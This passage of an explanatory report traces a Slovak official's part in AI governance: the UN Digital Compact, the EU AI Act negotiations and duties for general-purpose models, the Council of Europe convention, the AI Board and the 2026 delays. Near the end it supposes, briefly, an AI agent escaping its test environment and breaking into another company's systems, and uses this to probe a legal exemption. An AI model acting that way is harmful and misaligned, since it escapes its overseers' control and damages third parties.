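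### The UN Global Digital Compact and the Oxford lecture

While GPAI was reorganising, UN members were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that covered far more countries than GPAI. They adopted it in September 2024, and in its section on AI they committed to creating an international scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. The panel resembles what Canada had originally wanted GPAI to become. Brookings had urged the UN to bring existing organisations together rather than build new ones, but the General Assembly set up both the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

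Čorba led Slovakia's expert-level negotiations on the Compact, according to his OECD speaker biography. His Oxford biography from November 2024 mentions his work on the AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty but not the Compact. Slovakia was one of 193 UN members, and EU countries usually coordinate their positions in such talks, so no passage can be traced to him. In November 2025, Slovakia's foreign minister, Juraj Blanár, told the UN's technology envoy that the country backed the UN's efforts to set common rules for AI, according to TASR's *Blanar Meets UN Tech Envoy Gill to Discuss Global AI Rules*.

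Čorba gave his Oxford speech on the "allure and limits" of global AI governance two weeks after GPAI's first Plenary and a week before Belgrade. He then joined a panel with Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI; Sam Daws of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; and Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister. The organisers planned to ask what the UN could realistically achieve, whether competing blocs would emerge, how far science could inform AI policy and what role would remain for the OECD. Čorba had direct experience of these questions because he had worked on AI at the OECD, in GPAI and at the UN that year. No recording or report of the event appears to be public, so his answers are unknown.

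## The EU AI Act, from negotiation to application

Unlike the texts governments agreed at the OECD, in GPAI and at the UN, the AI Act allows authorities to fine companies that break it. According to his OECD speaker biography, Čorba led Slovakia's negotiations on the Act at "expert level". A negotiator in that role can influence the wording of a law but has little control over the result.

### How a national expert influences an EU law

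The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Officials from the member states then went through it article by article in the Council's working party on telecommunications, where the country holding the presidency chairs the meetings and writes the compromise drafts. A national expert collects the views of ministries at home, tells the presidency which passages cause problems and suggests other wording. Slovakia has just over one percent of the EU's population, so its expert will usually achieve more with a good argument and a few allies than by threatening to vote against.

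Disputes that the experts can't settle go to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, and then to ministers. Ministers adopted a common position on the Act in December 2022. The presidency used it as a mandate in "trilogues", closed talks with Parliament and the Commission. The presidency alone negotiates there for the member states. Between rounds, it reports to their experts and ambassadors, who tell it what concessions it may make.

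None of Čorba's statements in these meetings seem to be public. He spoke on instructions from his government, which changed in October 2023, weeks before the hardest part of the talks.

### The dispute over general-purpose AI in late 2023

Ministers had adopted their common position a week after ChatGPT's release, leaving most decisions about general-purpose AI for later. Parliament wanted the law itself to set duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. Spain, which held the presidency in late 2023, proposed a gradual approach with stricter rules for the most powerful models.

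The talks nearly broke down on 9 November. Delegates in the Council's working party objected to any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* identified France, Germany and Italy as the opponents of the Spanish approach. The three countries wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead of rules in the Act.

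The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, since the same model can write poems or screen job applicants, and they worried about burdening Europe's few model developers. The main objection was that a small company building recruitment software on someone else's model can't inspect the training data or repair a flaw in the model, so rules on uses alone would put the duty to comply on the firm least able to meet it.

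The experts faced a series of short deadlines over the next month. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said on 15 November that leaving the matter to later measures was "not the desired scenario". Mangin listed a working party meeting on 21 November, technical talks with Parliament on 24 November and a trilogue on 6 December in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. Ambassadors also had "intense discussions" on 1 December, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December after three days of talks, according to the Council of the EU's Hungarian-language press release, *Jogszabály a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2023).

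The result was closer to the Spanish proposal than to the French, German and Italian one, because the duties are in the law and the strictest apply only to the most powerful models. Codes remained as a way for companies to show that they comply. Press accounts of the dispute do not seem to place Slovakia on either side, and there is no public evidence of what Čorba argued for.

### What Slovakia put on record

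Slovakia's clearest documented position is a two-paragraph statement it attached to the minutes when ambassadors endorsed the deal on 2 February 2024 (Slovak Republic, 2024). Such a statement sets out how a government reads the text or what it wants to happen next, but doesn't change the law.

In the first paragraph of its statement, Slovakia encouraged the Commission to clarify the definition of an AI system further, in close alignment with the work of the OECD and similar organisations. Čorba had become chair of AIGO the month before and may well have drafted this, but the statement has no named author, and a small exporting country has its own reasons to want definitions that match those abroad. The Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025, but Slovakia can't take much credit for them because the Act already required them.

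The second paragraph is about purely personal, non-professional use of AI, which the Act exempts from the duties it places on users of AI systems. Slovakia stated that member states could still regulate such use in national law where no other EU law did so. On this reading, a government could, for example, punish someone for making a humiliating fake video of a neighbour. Slovakia did not mention general-purpose AI models in the statement.

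### The Reflection Group

Čorba also chaired a Reflection Group of European policymakers that discussed general-purpose AI outside the formal negotiations. The OECD profile lists the group's subject as "general purpose AI/foundation models", the terms used in the 2023 dispute, which suggests that the group began around then. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, gave the group operational support.

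Little else is known about the group, which does not seem to have published a list of members, an agenda or a paper. Officials may have used it to learn about the technology from each other or to coordinate their positions, and these would have quite different effects on a law.

In *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024), published three days before the ambassadors' vote, The Future Society urged governments and Parliament to pass the Act and praised its "careful regulations" for general-purpose AI. It later recommended changes to the code of practice for model developers. Because it was also supporting a group of policymakers on the same subject, a list of participants would have been useful. Officials often take outside help on technical subjects, and there is no sign of anything improper. The Future Society's opinions do not show what Čorba or the group's other members thought.

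### What the Act requires of model developers

The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that puts it on the EU market, to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to use it properly;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

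Providers that release a model under a free and open licence have only the last two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and could cause serious harm across the EU, for instance to public health or security.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the threshold. Half the data would bring the total down to about 6 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate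 a model below the threshold.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. All these duties also apply to models released under an open licence.

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, an academic analysis from August 2024, describes the rules as a shift from reacting to technology to regulating it in advance, but questions whether the Commission can enforce them and whether they will last. One difficulty is that the threshold measures the computation used in training, which is easy to count, but developers can make a model more capable without increasing it, for example by letting the model reason longer before it answers.

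### The Council of Europe's AI convention

While the EU was negotiating the Act, Čorba also represented Slovakia in talks on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee began work in 2022 and finished the text in March 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The Council of Europe adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September.

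The convention is a treaty open to countries outside Europe. It binds the states and organisations that ratify it, whereas the Act binds companies directly. Parties to the convention must make sure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other private companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks through other suitable measures. Critics saw this choice as a large gap. Supporters could answer that it kept countries with little AI legislation, such as the United States, in the talks.

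Enforcement differs even more. A company that sells unlawful recruitment software in Slovakia can face a fine under the Act. Under the convention, the state must provide remedies for people whose rights the software violates and report its progress to a conference of the parties, which can't fine anyone. Both texts largely leave out national security and defence.

Čorba had less freedom to negotiate the convention than "led negotiations" suggests, because in November 2022 the EU's governments authorised the Commission to negotiate it on the EU's behalf, mainly to keep it consistent with the Act. In June 2025, the Commission proposed that the EU conclude the convention, which would make it binding on the EU (Council of the EU, 2025). The EU plans to carry out its obligations through the Act and other existing laws, so the convention would change little for a Slovak company.

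### The AI Board and Slovakia's seat

Since the Act took effect on 1 August 2024, member states have coordinated its application through the AI Board. Under Article 65, each member state designates one representative for a three-year term, renewable once. A member state chairs the Board. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, acts as secretariat and attends without a vote. Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and the EU's data protection supervisor send observers.

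The Board advises on guidelines and secondary legislation, helps national authorities share expertise and discusses wider AI policy. The European Commission lists ten Board meetings between 10 September 2024 and 18 November 2026. In August 2025, the Board and the Commission confirmed that the code of practice for general-purpose AI was an adequate way for companies to show compliance, and in July 2026 they did the same for a code on labelling AI-generated content.

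Attendance records don't confirm that Čorba represented Slovakia at the AI Board's meetings, though he would have been an obvious choice. For the first meeting, the European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) gives Slovakia's participant only as the digital ministry, his employer. The minutes of the third meeting, held on 24 March 2025, list countries by two-letter codes (European Commission, *AI Board meeting*, 2025). The Board agreed at that meeting that members who wanted their position recorded would have to say so when they spoke.

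According to the same minutes, Board members reported shortages of money and technical experts, and several wanted more time to comment on the Commission's drafts. The AI Office's safety team briefed them on recent developments in AI technology, and there was "keen interest" in working more closely on safety. The minutes attribute none of this to Slovakia.

Radoslav Štefánek, the Slovak government's plenipotentiary for AI, publicly described himself as serving on the Board in a 2026 article for the American Chamber of Commerce in Slovakia (AmCham Slovakia). He had also worked at the digital ministry, according to a biography from AmCham Slovakia (2026). The ministry's name on the 2024 list therefore doesn't show which official attended.

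### The simplification law and the Commission's enforcement powers

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify the Act and delay part of it. According to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026), it wanted to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by up to 16 months and start them once it had confirmed that the necessary technical standards were ready. Companies would have gained time without knowing exactly how much.

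Governments and Parliament chose fixed dates instead. Parliament voted for the compromise on 16 June 2026, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026), and ministers approved it on 29 June. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates for high-risk systems and lists a new ban on AI practices that involve generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

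| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

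The rules on general-purpose AI, which nearly stopped the Act in 2023, are in force before most of the rules on high-risk systems, which were at the centre of the original proposal. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, evaluate it, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out the procedure, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains. The Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a model. Before it fines a company, it must present preliminary findings, give the company access to the file and allow a written reply.

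The Commission's powers before a model reaches the market are less clear, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development up to that point. If an AI agent built on an unreleased model escaped its developer's test environment and broke into another company's computers, the developer could argue that the exemption covered the test. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that the test became real-world testing when the agent reached outside systems.

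### Application in Slovakia

The Act applies in Slovakia without a national law, but the country still has to decide which authorities enforce it. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name them. Bird & Bird's *Slovakia*, an undated law-firm guide, describes a proposed Slovak AI act that would divide the enforcement powers, including oversight of the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale. Several AI Board members had asked the Commission for guidance on that oversight. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Slovakia*, also undated, reports that Slovakia has no stand-alone AI act and has begun amending sector-specific laws. It is unclear whether parliament had passed the proposed act by December 2026.

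A delay would most affect people in Slovakia who want to complain about a banned use of AI, because national authorities handle those cases. It would matter much less for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission supervises itself.

Slovakia's ministers have spoken about the Act mainly in terms of innovation. According to MIRRI SR (2024), Richard Raši, then the digital minister, discussed regulatory sandboxes with the French ambassador. In these sandboxes, companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. A repost dates the meeting to November 2024, but Raši still expected the Act to be approved that May. The 2026 law also postponed the deadline for setting up the sandboxes.

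Čorba does not seem to have commented publicly on the Act's burden on companies, its timing or its effect on safety. He did join a panel on AI regulation with Michal Číž of SAPIE, which promotes digital innovation; Tomáš Jucha of AmCham; and Matúš Mesarčík, a specialist in AI ethics and law at the Kempelen Institute. But in place of a summary, ITAPA's *Discussion "Regulation of AI"* has only a request for a transcript, which an automatic writing tool apparently left there.
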